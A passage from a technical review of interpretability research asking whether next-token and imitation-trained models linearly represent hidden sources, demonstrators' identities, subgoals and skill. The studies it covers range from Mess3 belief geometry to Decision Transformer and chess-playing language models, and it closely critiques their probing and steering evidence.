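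The account also predicted that a single attention head would fall short when $x$ is above 1/3, because the factor is then negative and the corrections alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse, and adding a second head, which subtracts where the first one adds, solved the problem. Adding up separate corrections doesn't fully implement Bayes' rule, because what a token implies depends on the tokens before it, so the MLP then transforms the sum into the shape of the full Bayesian belief. A probe that reads the stream between the attention and the MLP would therefore find a distorted version of the belief.

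### From a hidden state to a hidden source

A Mess3 state is a poor stand-in for a demonstrator. With the settings above it lasts ten tokens on average, whereas a chess player stays for the whole game. The closest synthetic equivalent comes from Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *The geometry of nonergodic composition*. Each of their sequences comes from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. A random choice at the start decides which, and the source never changes after that. The ideal belief covers six states, three for each source, and has the form

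$$\eta = (w_1 \eta_1,\; w_2 \eta_2), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

The weight $w_k$ is the probability that source $k$ is active, and $\eta_k$ is the belief about the hidden state if source $k$ is active. The weight $w_k$ corresponds to the weight on a demonstrator in the earlier mixture formula.

A linear map from a trained transformer's residual stream recovered these beliefs on new contexts with an $R^2$ of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The three entries for a source add up to its weight, so a linear map that recovers the whole belief also recovers the source's identity. A next-token forecast could not supply the whole belief, because the forecast has only two free numbers and the belief has five. As evidence for one source accumulates, the part of the activations that represents the other source's states shrinks towards zero.

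This is good evidence that next-token training can make a fixed hidden source linearly readable. The evidence is correlational, however, and the experiment has only two candidate sources. A chess website has many players, some of them nearly indistinguishable, and an experiment with two sources can't show whether a network would represent each player separately or only sort them into broad types. Ray and colleagues also note that the geometry emerges most cleanly when the network's initial weights are small.

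### Several hidden variables at once

Each chess player has a skill level and a style. Three skill levels and three styles give nine combinations, so a joint belief about one player needs eight free numbers. Separate beliefs about skill and style need two each, four in total. These lose no information if skill and style are independent given the moves, but otherwise they leave out the correlation between the two.

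Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief or a separate belief for each part of a process. They ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token, one of 432, so nothing in the data marked the parts. A joint belief would vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, and five separate beliefs in $5 \times 2 = 10$. Before training, about 100 dimensions covered 95% of the variation in the activations. After training, 11 did, and the subspaces for the five processes were nearly at right angles to one another.

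In a second test, Shai and colleagues replaced a share of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and keeping them separate makes predictions worse. The networks' activations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training. They gained dimensions later, and gained more when there was more noise. If the same happens with human data, a briefly trained model might represent skill and style as independent even when they aren't independent in its training data.

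The five processes in the main experiment ran independently, but demonstrators often respond to one another. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied two artificial agents in a loop. Each agent has hidden states, receives the other's latest action, and acts according to probabilities that depend on both. The first agent is a version of Mess3 in which the incoming action selects one of two settings. The second has two hidden states and two actions. A four-layer transformer learned to predict both agents' actions in sequences of eight steps.

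Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they remain so. The record shows both agents' actions, and each action depends on the agent's own hidden state and on what the other agent visibly did, so it gives no further evidence about the other's hidden state. A chess website that pairs players of similar strength would violate the starting condition. Separate beliefs take fewer numbers to represent than a joint belief. The first agent has three hidden states. The second has two, but the observer must also track its latest action, which makes four possibilities. A joint belief over the $3 \times 4 = 12$ combinations needs 11 free numbers, while separate beliefs need $2 + 3 = 5$.

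The difference in size between joint and separate beliefs grows quickly with more agents. In a version of the game "telephone", $N$ agents pass symbols around a ring, and each has nine possibilities. A joint belief takes $9^N - 1$ numbers, while separate beliefs take $8N$. For three agents, that is 728 and 24. In networks trained on three, four or five agents, the number of dimensions that covered 95% of the variation in the activations was within one of the number expected for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

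In the two-agent loop, linear probes recovered the belief about each agent from the last layer with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. This result should be compared with an untrained network, because even a random network can retain much of the input over eight steps. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, probes reached at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 afterwards, so training cut the unexplained share of the variance from as much as 17% to at most 0.2%. Probes for shuffled beliefs stayed near zero throughout.

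### Changing the belief about one agent

To find out whether the network uses these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one of them. They first fitted a regression in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting the activations $h$ from the two beliefs:

$$h \approx c + E_1 b_1 + E_2 b_2.$$

They then took the belief $b_1'$ about the first agent that a different sequence implies, and added $E_1(b_1' - b_1)$ to the residual stream. The network should now predict as if it had belief $b_1'$ about the first agent and its old belief $b_2$ about the second. Bayes' rule gives the correct forecast for this combination, so there is an exact target. Ehrlich and colleagues measured the distance to it with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and computed the share of the gap that the edit closed:

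$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{edited} \,\|\, \text{target})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{unedited} \,\|\, \text{target})}.$$

This belief patching closed about 98% of the gap. Partial edits produced forecasts close to the correct ones for intermediate beliefs, which suggests the network had learned how forecasts depend on beliefs in general rather than just memorising cases.

The edit comes after the last layer, where only a rescaling step and the output scores remain. It therefore shows that the forecast depends on the encoded belief, but doesn't test whether the network uses that belief to form later ones. Ehrlich and colleagues also found that simply inverting the probes was an unreliable way to make the edit, because the probes sometimes picked up minor directions that varied with the belief but had little effect on the output. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak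 evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

One of the four edits failed in loops where one agent was of a third type, a two-state process called the simple nonunifilar source. The other three closed between 69% and 90% of the gap. The failed edit, which changed the belief about that agent's Mess3 partner, closed −41%, leaving the forecast further from the target than with no edit. An edit that avoided the directions encoding the other agent improved this to 14%. Overlap between the two encodings doesn't explain the failure, since patching worked in other loops with similar overlap, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave the cause open. With human data there would be no exact target, so such a failure would be much harder to notice.

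Hiding one agent's actions, which Ehrlich and colleagues call coarse-graining, entangles the observer's beliefs about the two agents. An unexpected action by the visible agent might reflect its own hidden state or something the other agent did out of view. For a pair of agents with five hidden states each, hiding one agent's actions raised the ideal belief from 8 dimensions to about 22, even though the observer had less information. Networks trained on five random versions of this process needed 16 dimensions on average with both agents' actions and about 27 with only one agent's, and every one-sided network needed more than its two-sided counterpart. The effect was clear when counting the dimensions that account for 95% of the variation in the activations, but not for 80%. A model trained on only one side of many conversations may therefore have no separate belief about the speaker for a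 probe to find.

Finding separate beliefs doesn't show that there were two agents. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint record of two streams can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. The description is useful only when it is simpler than the alternatives.

### Agents who share a trait

The experiments so far test whether a network tracks a particular source. A probe for skill or honesty needs the network to also represent a property that many demonstrators share. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) studied this with artificial agents that write equations. Each operator has a true and a false meaning. For example, the true answer to "3 op 2" might be 5, by addition, and the false answer 1, by subtraction. Every equation starts with a token naming the agent that wrote it.

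In the first dataset, agents A and B used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and agents C and D at most 20% of the time. In the second, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer on each dataset and then trained linear probes, at the equals sign, to predict whether the model's answer would be true. They fitted the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the other half. With 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators, the probes did better on the first dataset. On the second, the results varied widely from run to run. An agent's honesty about one operator doesn't predict its honesty about another in that dataset, so there is no reason to expect a probe fitted on half of the operators to work on the other half.

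Joshi and colleagues conclude that a probe can read truth from the activations when truthful agents form a recognisable group, which they call a persona. But they held out operators rather than agents, so a probe could learn that equations by A and B are usually true. This rule works in the first dataset and fails in the second, whether or not the network has grouped the agents.

A second experiment gives better evidence of grouping. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on seven agents, but for four of them the training data covered only three of the four operators. When the other agents included a truthful group and an untruthful agent, the model gave truthful answers on the missing operator for an agent that had been truthful on the other three. Without such a group, it gave mostly false answers for the most truthful of the four, because the most similar agent in the data was untruthful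 about the missing operator. The model had evidently learned to treat similar agents alike, so whether it generalized an agent's truthfulness depended on which agents were similar.

Joshi and colleagues also found that the model computes both the true and the false answer. In the model trained with a truthful group, linear probes predicted the true answer to an equation at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, for both truthful and untruthful agents. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right at most 48% of the time. Even when a probe can read the correct answer, the model may be about to give the false one because it is imitating an untruthful agent.

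The agent's name is part of the input in all these tests, so the network never has to infer who is writing. The same paper comes closer to testing such inference with Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. A probe on the question alone predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%, somewhat better than guessing. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detects the question's style or a false assumption in it.

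### How closely trained networks follow Bayes' rule

A high $R^2$ shows that activations lie close to the ideal belief, but the network may still update beliefs incorrectly in some respects. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler*, tested the updating directly in transformers that learn to choose between the arms of a slot machine. One of them, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, trains on records of pulls and rewards from many machines, each labelled with that machine's best arm. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it becomes a posterior sampler, which draws one possible machine from its current beliefs and pulls that machine's best arm. This method is also known as Thompson sampling.

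A posterior sampler must pass two tests. First, only the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm should matter, so sorting the record by reward, or changing individual rewards while keeping each arm's average, should have no effect. Second, the action probabilities should stay the same on average when the model continues the record with its own predictions, which is called the martingale property. The original model doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next pull and reward in records of an expert player.

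All three models failed the first test in every setting, over 5,000 random machines each time. The two variants also failed the martingale test in every setting except 2 of the 15 in which GDPT continued records it had collected itself from machines with all-or-nothing rewards. An architecture that ignores the order of the record passed the sorting test automatically but failed the others. GDPT's total reward was close to Thompson sampling's in one type of task, so good decisions don't prove that a model is doing Bayesian updating.

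The martingale failures of DPT′ are hard to interpret because even an ideal DPT′ could fail. Suppose that arm 2 pays half the time, and that arm 1 pays either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal odds. DPT′ continues the record with pulls of the best arm, so whenever it generates a pull of arm 1, the reward is drawn as if arm 1 were good. If it then treats the generated pulls as ordinary ones, the probability that arm 1 is best rises from 0.5 to 0.66 on average after one step. GDPT predicts ordinary pulls, so its failures are better evidence. The tests can detect very small departures, so their tiny p-values show that the departures are systematic, not that they are large.

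Chen and colleagues looked only at outputs, and a network's activations can encode a better belief than its outputs reflect. Balcells and colleagues found signs of this in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Without further training, they gave the language models prompts containing 20,000 tokens from hidden Markov models, using 40 processes that the language models predict well. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When they edited activations along the probes' directions, inserting the correct belief left predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse. But for most processes, the main model predicted only about as accurately as an ideal observer who remembers the last three to five tokens. In most cases, a trained linear readout of the model's layers gave better forecasts than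 the model's own output.

These models had to learn the process from the prompt as well as track its state, and their predictions stopped improving only after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Balcells and colleagues fitted their main probes on tokens after the 15,000th. Probes worked less well near the start of the prompt. A chess player typically makes a few dozen moves in a game, so a model that had to learn an unfamiliar player's habits from one game would have far less data.

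## Models trained on the recorded behaviour of simulated agents, robots and drivers

Recordings of simulated robots and vehicles resemble human data more closely than the output of a hidden Markov model does. The experimenter still knows which policy produced each recording and what its goal was. But the ideal belief is usually too complicated to compute, so the experimenter has no exact target to compare a probe with.

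What a reading shows depends on how information about the demonstrator got into the network. The experimenter may supply it as an input, or the designer may build in a latent variable, a small set of numbers reserved for whatever distinguishes one recording from another. A plain next-action predictor has neither, so a probe has to find the information among all the other activations. Only results from plain predictors can show that learning to imitate is enough to make a network represent its demonstrators.

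### Skill as an input

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained transformers on recordings from agents of mixed quality in video games and robot simulations. These environments pay rewards, and the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end of the recording is called the return-to-go:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

For each step, the model's input contains the return-to-go, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, in that order, and the model learns to predict each action from what comes before it. After training, a user enters a target return, and the model produces the kind of actions that led to such a return in the recordings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as closer to conditional behaviour cloning than to methods that learn the value of each action.

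The target largely controls how skilfully the model acts. In Pong and two of the robot tasks, the returns the model achieved matched the targets almost perfectly. The target matters most when the data come from several demonstrators. One dataset for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, combines a million steps from an expert with a million from a "medium" policy that scores about a third as much. On a scale where the expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer scored 108.1 when trained on this mixture, and behaviour cloning scored 36.6. When trained on data from the medium policy alone, they scored 74.0 and 77.3 respectively.

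However, the model doesn't have to infer the demonstrator's skill here, because the return-to-go largely reveals it. A probe that detected an "expert" in the activations might only be recovering the return-to-go from the input. Return is also an imperfect measure of skill. In one task, the agent has to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 recordings of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time, so the successes in the data came from luck rather than a skilled demonstrator. When they set the return-to-go to indicate success, the model succeeded 94.6% of the time.

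One result hints that the model infers something about who is acting. When Chen and colleagues cut the model's history to a single step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. Each observation already contained several video frames, so the model didn't need the history to see how the ball was moving. The recordings came from an agent at many stages of its training, and they suggest that the history lets the model identify which policy produced the actions. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and the history could help in other ways.

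No published study seems to have probed a plain Decision Transformer for the policy that produced its data. The Walker mixture would be a natural place to start, since the experimenter knows which half each recording comes from. The experiment would have to remove the return-to-go or compare recordings with similar returns, because otherwise that input would nearly identify the policy from the first step.

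### Finding an agent's subgoal in a plain predictor

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for intent in models that had no component reserved for it. Their first environment is a 7 by 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, numbered 0 to 7, in random places. An agent has to step on the colours in a set order, such as 0-1-4-5-0-1, and a wrong colour ends the episode. The order is always built from the pairs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7, and the agent's current subgoal is the pair it is working on. The demonstrators take shortest paths, and the recordings contain only their observations and actions, with no rewards or mention of the task. A six-layer transformer was trained on these recordings to predict the next action, with little or no weight in the training loss on predicting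 the next observation.

In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to walk to coloured areas in order, and each colour is a separate subgoal. A state-space model, which is a kind of recurrent network, predicts the turning forces at the ant's eight joints.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the agent's current subgoal only in the grid world. The four subgoals are equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The probes' accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and rose to about 50% around the middle of the network. They gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent moved and evidence accumulated. In networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, accuracy fell again in the layers close to the output.

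The rules of the task show how much more the recordings contain. Once the agent has stepped on colour 0, it must be working on the pair 0-1, and such steps make up about half of the recording if all stretches between colours take equally long on average. During the other half, the agent is on its way to the first colour of a pair. Each of the 16 training tasks has three pairs, and after any given pair only two of the others ever follow. An observer who knows the tasks and notes which colours the agent has touched, but ignores where it is heading, would be right about 71% of the time:

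$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\right) \approx 0.71.$$

The fractions in brackets are the chances of guessing the first, second and third pair. The probes beat guessing but recovered much less than can be recovered from the recordings. Either the network didn't track the rest, or it stored it in a non-linear form. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't probe an untrained network, so it is also unclear how much of the 50% is due to training.

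Their evidence from interventions is stronger. For each subgoal $g$ they trained a matrix $U^{(g)}$, which they call a controller, to change the residual stream at one layer while the rest of the network stayed fixed:

$$\tilde h = h + U^{(g)} h.$$

This is a form of steering in which the change depends on the current activations. Kobayashi and colleagues trained the controllers on data with subgoal labels, then switched them on one after another to carry out the task 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3. This task is twice as long as any training task, and no two consecutive subgoals in it follow each other in that order in the training data. Without controllers, the network would complete such a task roughly once in a million attempts. With controllers near the middle of the network, it succeeded at a high rate. The same approach worked for the ant.

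The controllers show that a linear change at mid-depth can set the agent's subgoal, so the later layers must be able to turn a subgoal into a route. But the controllers came from training on behaviour rather than from the probes, so the network may not normally use the directions the probes found.

### Why the best layer to read may be the wrong layer to steer

The probes worked from the middle of the network up to the last layers, whereas the controllers worked best near the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the computation needed to turn a subgoal into an action. For example, an agent trying to reach a red cell to the north may have to go west first because a wall is in the way. To choose that action, the network has to combine the subgoal with the positions of the agent and the wall, which takes several layers. Replacing "red" with "blue" near the middle leaves enough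 layers to compute the route to blue.

After the last layer, only the essentially linear conversion into action scores remains. A controller there computes a linear function of the activations, so it can select the first step towards blue only if that step is already linearly readable. It may not be, because computing a route to a cell that the agent is unlikely to visit does little to improve the network's predictions. The activations may still encode "red", but changing that encoding after the last layer is too late to affect the action.

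Steering can also fail if it comes before the network has combined the clues in the recording, because later layers may infer the old subgoal again and undo the change. An experimenter who finds that steering has no effect at the layer with the best probe score should try earlier layers before concluding that the network doesn't use the property.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found the subgoals without labels. They trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate controllers and time the switches between them, mainly so as to predict the recorded actions better. Its switches matched the real changes of subgoal almost perfectly, although it had access to the whole recording, including later steps. When they trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. The division into subgoals therefore seems to come from the first network's ordinary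 training.

The metacontroller's codes had a smaller effect on behaviour. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that were active when the ant reached blue, and applied them at step 30 in new layouts. This raised the ant's success at reaching blue from 23% to 36%. None of the ant's training tasks goes straight from colour 0 to colour 1, but the code for colour 1 raised its success at that move from 10% to 24%.

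Training on next-action prediction alone may not always be enough for a network to develop subgoals that controllers can use. Some grid-world networks developed none when predicting the next observation counted for very little in training, though Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this is a quirk of their environment. The agents in these experiments also pursue their subgoals openly, so the results don't show whether a probe could detect a goal that a demonstrator is hiding.

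### Recognising a demonstrator by where they have been

A demonstrator's identity is easier to confuse with something else. Imagine that a delivery firm records two drivers, Ada and Ben. The dispatcher sends Ada mostly into the city, which makes up 90% of her recorded steps, and Ben mostly onto the motorway, so that the city makes up only 10% of his. On either kind of road, Ada brakes at 60% of steps and Ben at 40%. If we treat the steps as independent, the evidence from one step is the sum of two terms:

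$$\ln\frac{P(s,a \mid \text{Ada})}{P(s,a \mid \text{Ben})} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{Ada}}(s)}{p_{\text{Ben}}(s)} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{Ada}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{Ben}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The first term comes from the road and the second from the driving. When Ada is at the wheel, the road provides an average of $0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$ nats of evidence per step, and the driving provides $0.2 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.08$. After ten steps, a classifier that counts city streets is right 99.9% of the time, while one that counts braking is right 73% of the time. A probe with access to both will rely mostly on the roads. If the dispatcher then swaps the routes, the classifier that counts streets will be wrong 99.9% of the time, while the one that counts braking will still be right 73% of the time.

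In this dataset the road is good evidence of who is driving, so a model can reasonably infer the driver from it. An experimenter would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 99.9% result that the probe has detected a driving style.

The shortcut depends on the drivers facing different situations to begin with. For a complete recording $\tau$ in one environment, the probability under demonstrator $k$ is

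$$P(\tau \mid k) = p_k(s_1) \prod_t \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The last factor is the same for all demonstrators. If they also start in the same situations, the states add no evidence beyond the actions that led to them. A probe could still use the states as a proxy for the actions. For instance, a robot that walks badly spends more time close to falling, and a probe could learn to detect that posture. It would then misclassify a robot that walks well but starts in that posture.

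*Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) designed its tests around this problem. Kang and Narasimhan trained models on unlabelled episodes, each from a single policy. In their method, every training episode has a latent variable of 64 numbers, which adjusts a shared network that maps states to actions. For a new episode, they freeze the shared network and adjust only the latent variable until the network predicts that episode's actions well. A linear probe then predicts the demonstrator from the 64 numbers. Since these numbers are meant to capture how actions depend on states, they should contain less information about the states themselves. The methods they compared it with use an encoder, a network that compresses the episode's history into a latent variable.

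Kang and Narasimhan's probe scores all come from built-in representations rather than the ordinary activations of a next-action predictor, but their tests would work for any probe. The demonstrators stay the same between training and testing, while the situations change. In the specialisation test, as they call it, models learn from usual situations and are tested on unusual ones, and the generalisation test does the reverse.

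Kang and Narasimhan's results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show why such tests matter. On public recordings of policies from different stages of training, all four main methods reached 100% probe accuracy, which they attribute to the policies often visiting separate sets of states. They then made longer recordings in which the states overlapped more. On the largest set of these recordings, the specialisation test gave 100% for their method and between 50% and 76% for the others, averaged over two training runs.

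Their method did not repeat that perfect score on the generalisation test, where it reached 74.4% and the best rival reached 72.4%. A different classifier, which copies the label of the most similar known episode, scored at least 98.7% on this test with all four methods. The representations therefore contained almost all the information needed to identify the policy, but not in a form that the linear probe could fully use. A model that predicts actions well may not be the best at separating the demonstrators. In the specialisation test on the largest Hopper set, the transformer encoder had the lowest median error in predicting actions, but its probe accuracy was 76%.

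Kang and Narasimhan write that their method had the highest probe accuracy on their synthetic data, 61.1%, but their table shows a rival method with the same score, less variation between runs and better results on the nearest-neighbour test. The text also calls this the specialisation test, while the table labels it generalisation.

The numbers for human demonstrators are less consistent still. Kang and Narasimhan report probe accuracy in the specialisation test twice, once in their main results and once in an appendix:

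| Recordings | Their method: main / appendix | Transformer encoder: main / appendix | Encoder with diffusion model: main / appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 drivers | 19.0% / 19.1% | 14.3% / 14.3% | 7.1% / 7.1% |
| People controlling a robot arm (DROID) | 50.0% / 66.7% | 75.0% / 66.7% | 100.0% / 50.0% |
| Chess players (Lichess) | 50.2% / 35.0% | 69.6% / 49.2% | 58.0% / 38.8% |

For the robot arm, the method with a perfect score in the main results has the lowest score in the appendix, so these numbers can't support any ranking of the methods. In chess, the transformer encoder ranks first in both, although its accuracy differs by about 20 percentage points between the two.

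The Formula 1 scores agree much better. With 21 drivers, guessing would be right 4.8% of the time, so 19% is well above chance. The exception is the Monaco Grand Prix. When models trained on Monaco were tested on the other circuits, the accuracy of Kang and Narasimhan's method fell to 5.3%, barely better than guessing. Their plots also show that the latent variable separates the tracks more clearly than the drivers, even though the method was designed to avoid the shortcut.

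Kang and Narasimhan conclude that their method is best when identification requires a complex relation between states and actions, and that encoders can compete where shortcuts are available. The Hopper results fit this conclusion, but they didn't separately measure how strong the shortcuts were. One of their baselines counts combinations of states and actions, but none uses the states alone. A state-only classifier would show how much of the encoder's success in chess comes from, say, recognising a player's favourite openings.

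### Skill as a built-in estimate

Robotics researchers have another reason to estimate skill, which is to keep a robot from copying the mistakes of poor demonstrators. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced a method called ILEED for this purpose. It assumes that everyone is trying to follow one optimal policy $\pi^*$ and sometimes acts at random instead:

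$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $\rho_i(s)$ is the expertise of demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$, between 0 and 1. The method learns the policy and the expertise together by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions. Each recording must be labelled with its demonstrator, so the method estimates the skill of known individuals and does not infer who is acting.

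Beliaev and colleagues tried this on human chess endgames with only kings and pawns. They divided the players into five groups by rating, without telling the model which groups were stronger. From the weakest group to the strongest, the estimated expertise was 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. These estimates rank the groups correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 120, but the top two groups differ by only 0.0001.

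The absolute values of the expertise estimates mean less than their order. Suppose a demonstrator chooses the first of two actions 80% of the time. They could have full expertise in a policy that chooses it 80% of the time, or an expertise of 0.6 in a policy that always chooses it, because $0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8$. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the data can be used to distinguish such cases under certain conditions, one of which is that the skills each situation requires are already known. ILEED also treats every departure from the common policy as random error, so it may underrate a strong player with unusual habits. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for expertise is a simple model of how people fall short.

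Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, model errors as coming from a second policy instead of as random. In their model, every recorded state and action comes either from an optimal policy or from a suboptimal one that all demonstrators share. A demonstrator's expertise $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of their data that comes from the optimal policy. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator supplied each state and action. An action typical of demonstrators with high $\alpha_i$ is probably optimal, and identifying such actions improves the estimates of $\alpha_i$. The classifier doesn't identify which of the two policies is optimal, so an expert has to label a few examples. In their tests, a single example worked about as well as five.

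For simulated robots with expertise between 0.1 and 0.9, the method's estimates of expertise were off by less than 0.004. When all the demonstrators were poor, with expertise between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors ranged from about 0.03 to 0.13. In the ant task, the method estimated average expertise at nearly 0.2 instead of 0.1. The method learns from differences between demonstrators, which were very small in this test.

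The shortcut may also partly explain the near-perfect estimates. Pan and colleagues built each demonstrator by mixing data from an early and a late stage of one agent's training, and Kang and Narasimhan warn that policies from different stages often visit separate states. The classifier uses both states and actions, so it could score highly partly by recognising when a robot is in a position that only the trained agent reaches. Checking this would require a test with matched states.

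### Driving style and changing intent

Latent variables can also represent style or intent. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) models a person whose intent may change during a task. One part of the model gives the probability of each action given the intent, and another gives the probability of moving from one intent to the next. The algorithm alternates between finding the most likely sequence of intents in each recording and improving both parts. It needs the set of possible intents in advance. Seo and Unhelkar point out that models with different intents can produce the same states and actions, so good imitation doesn't guarantee that the inferred intents are correct.

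In *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, Morton and Kochenderfer (2017) simulated passive drivers (slow, keeping their distance), aggressive drivers (fast, following closely), tailgaters (slow, following closely) and speeders (fast, keeping their distance) on an oval track. An encoder compressed each recording into two numbers, and a second network predicted the driver's actions from them and the current traffic. The four kinds of driver formed largely separate clusters, although the training data had no labels and the method did not assume a number of styles.

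This test doesn't rule out the state shortcut either. To display the clusters, Morton and Kochenderfer ran separate simulations in which all the cars on the track had the same style. The encoder's input included the distances and relative speeds of nearby cars, so the surrounding traffic could reveal the style. Giving all the cars the same style was reasonable, because an aggressive driver stuck behind a passive one would look passive, but it means the plot doesn't isolate the individual driver's policy. Morton and Kochenderfer also showed that changing the two numbers changes how the simulated car drives. This is expected of a network that takes those numbers as input, and it doesn't show whether a plain predictor would represent style.

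Morton and Kochenderfer also tested a plain predictor, an LSTM without a reserved latent variable. It first processed five seconds of earlier driving, and they note that it may have inferred the driver's style from this. The LSTM predicted speeds less accurately than the model with the latent variable, but that model had an advantage because its encoder had already processed the trajectory it had to reproduce. They did not probe the LSTM's activations, so we don't know whether the LSTM had learned to tell the four kinds of driver apart.

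## Chess: reading the skill of human players

Chess combines human demonstrators with good labels. Lichess has published more than two billion games with the players' ratings, and an engine such as Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, can score every move. Experimenters can therefore sort the demonstrators by skill and check whether changing a network makes it play better or worse. As with the robots, experimenters have no ideal belief to compare a probe with.

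Most chess ratings follow the Elo system or a close relative. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 1800 should score $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5}) \approx 0.76$ per game against a player rated 1600. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, put the same 200-point gap at roughly a 75% win rate and note that some Lichess players are 2600 points apart, or thirteen such steps. A rating sums up many games, and strong players have bad days, so it is a noisy label for the play in any one game.

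### A model that sees only the moves

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether a next-move predictor represents skill. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games written as text ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 ..."). They learned to predict the next character without being given ratings, rules or a picture of the board.

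The 16-layer network makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. None of the 100 games Karvonen sampled matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so the network isn't replaying games from memory. Linear probes recovered the contents of 99.6% of the squares, compared with 74.7% for a randomly initialised network. When Karvonen erased a piece from the activations without changing the game text, 92% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board, up from 41% without the edit. The network therefore tracks the position and uses that record to choose moves.

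Karvonen first fitted a linear regression to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points. Players' ratings can differ by 2600 points, but most players in the data are much closer together, and the majority of games fall between 1550 and 1900. If exactly half of them did, and ratings followed a bell curve, always guessing the middle rating would give an average error of about 207 points. The same regression on a random network was off by 215, so training the network cut the error by only about 30%. The remaining 150 points are still a substantial difference in skill, enough for the stronger player to score 70%.

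Karvonen then made the task easier by keeping only players rated below 1550 or above 2050. A player from the upper group should score at least 95% against one from the lower group. The best probes put 90.5% of players in the right group on the 16-layer network and 88.6% on the 8-layer network. On random networks of the same sizes, the best probes reached 69.3% and 70.2%, respectively.

The gap of about 20 percentage points is good evidence that learning to predict moves makes skill more readable. But the test excludes players rated between 1550 and 2050, who account for most of the games, so the 90.5% result doesn't show whether a probe could distinguish a 1700 player from a 1900 player. Karvonen also didn't compare the probes with a classifier that sees only the moves. Chess allows an unusually good baseline of this kind, because Stockfish could score White's first 25 moves and a threshold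 on the average score would sort the players. Without it, we don't know how much of the available evidence the network picked up. Karvonen tested the probes on new games but doesn't mention holding out players. This probably matters little, since a linear probe on 512 numbers has little capacity to memorise thousands of individuals.

The skill probes were most accurate at the last layer, while the board probes peaked at layer 12 of 16 and layer 6 of 8. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network works out the board and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and that this estimate then influences which candidate it picks. The layer pattern only weakly supports this, because skill probes on the random networks also improved with depth, which Karvonen could not explain.

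### Steering the model towards stronger play

Karvonen computed a skill vector by taking the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The intervention adds this vector at several layers for every character of the game, or subtracts it to make the network play worse. Karvonen tried several strengths and sets of layers and kept those that left at least 98% of moves legal. Each network then played 5,000 games per condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Half of the conditions began from the normal starting position, and half began with 20 random moves.

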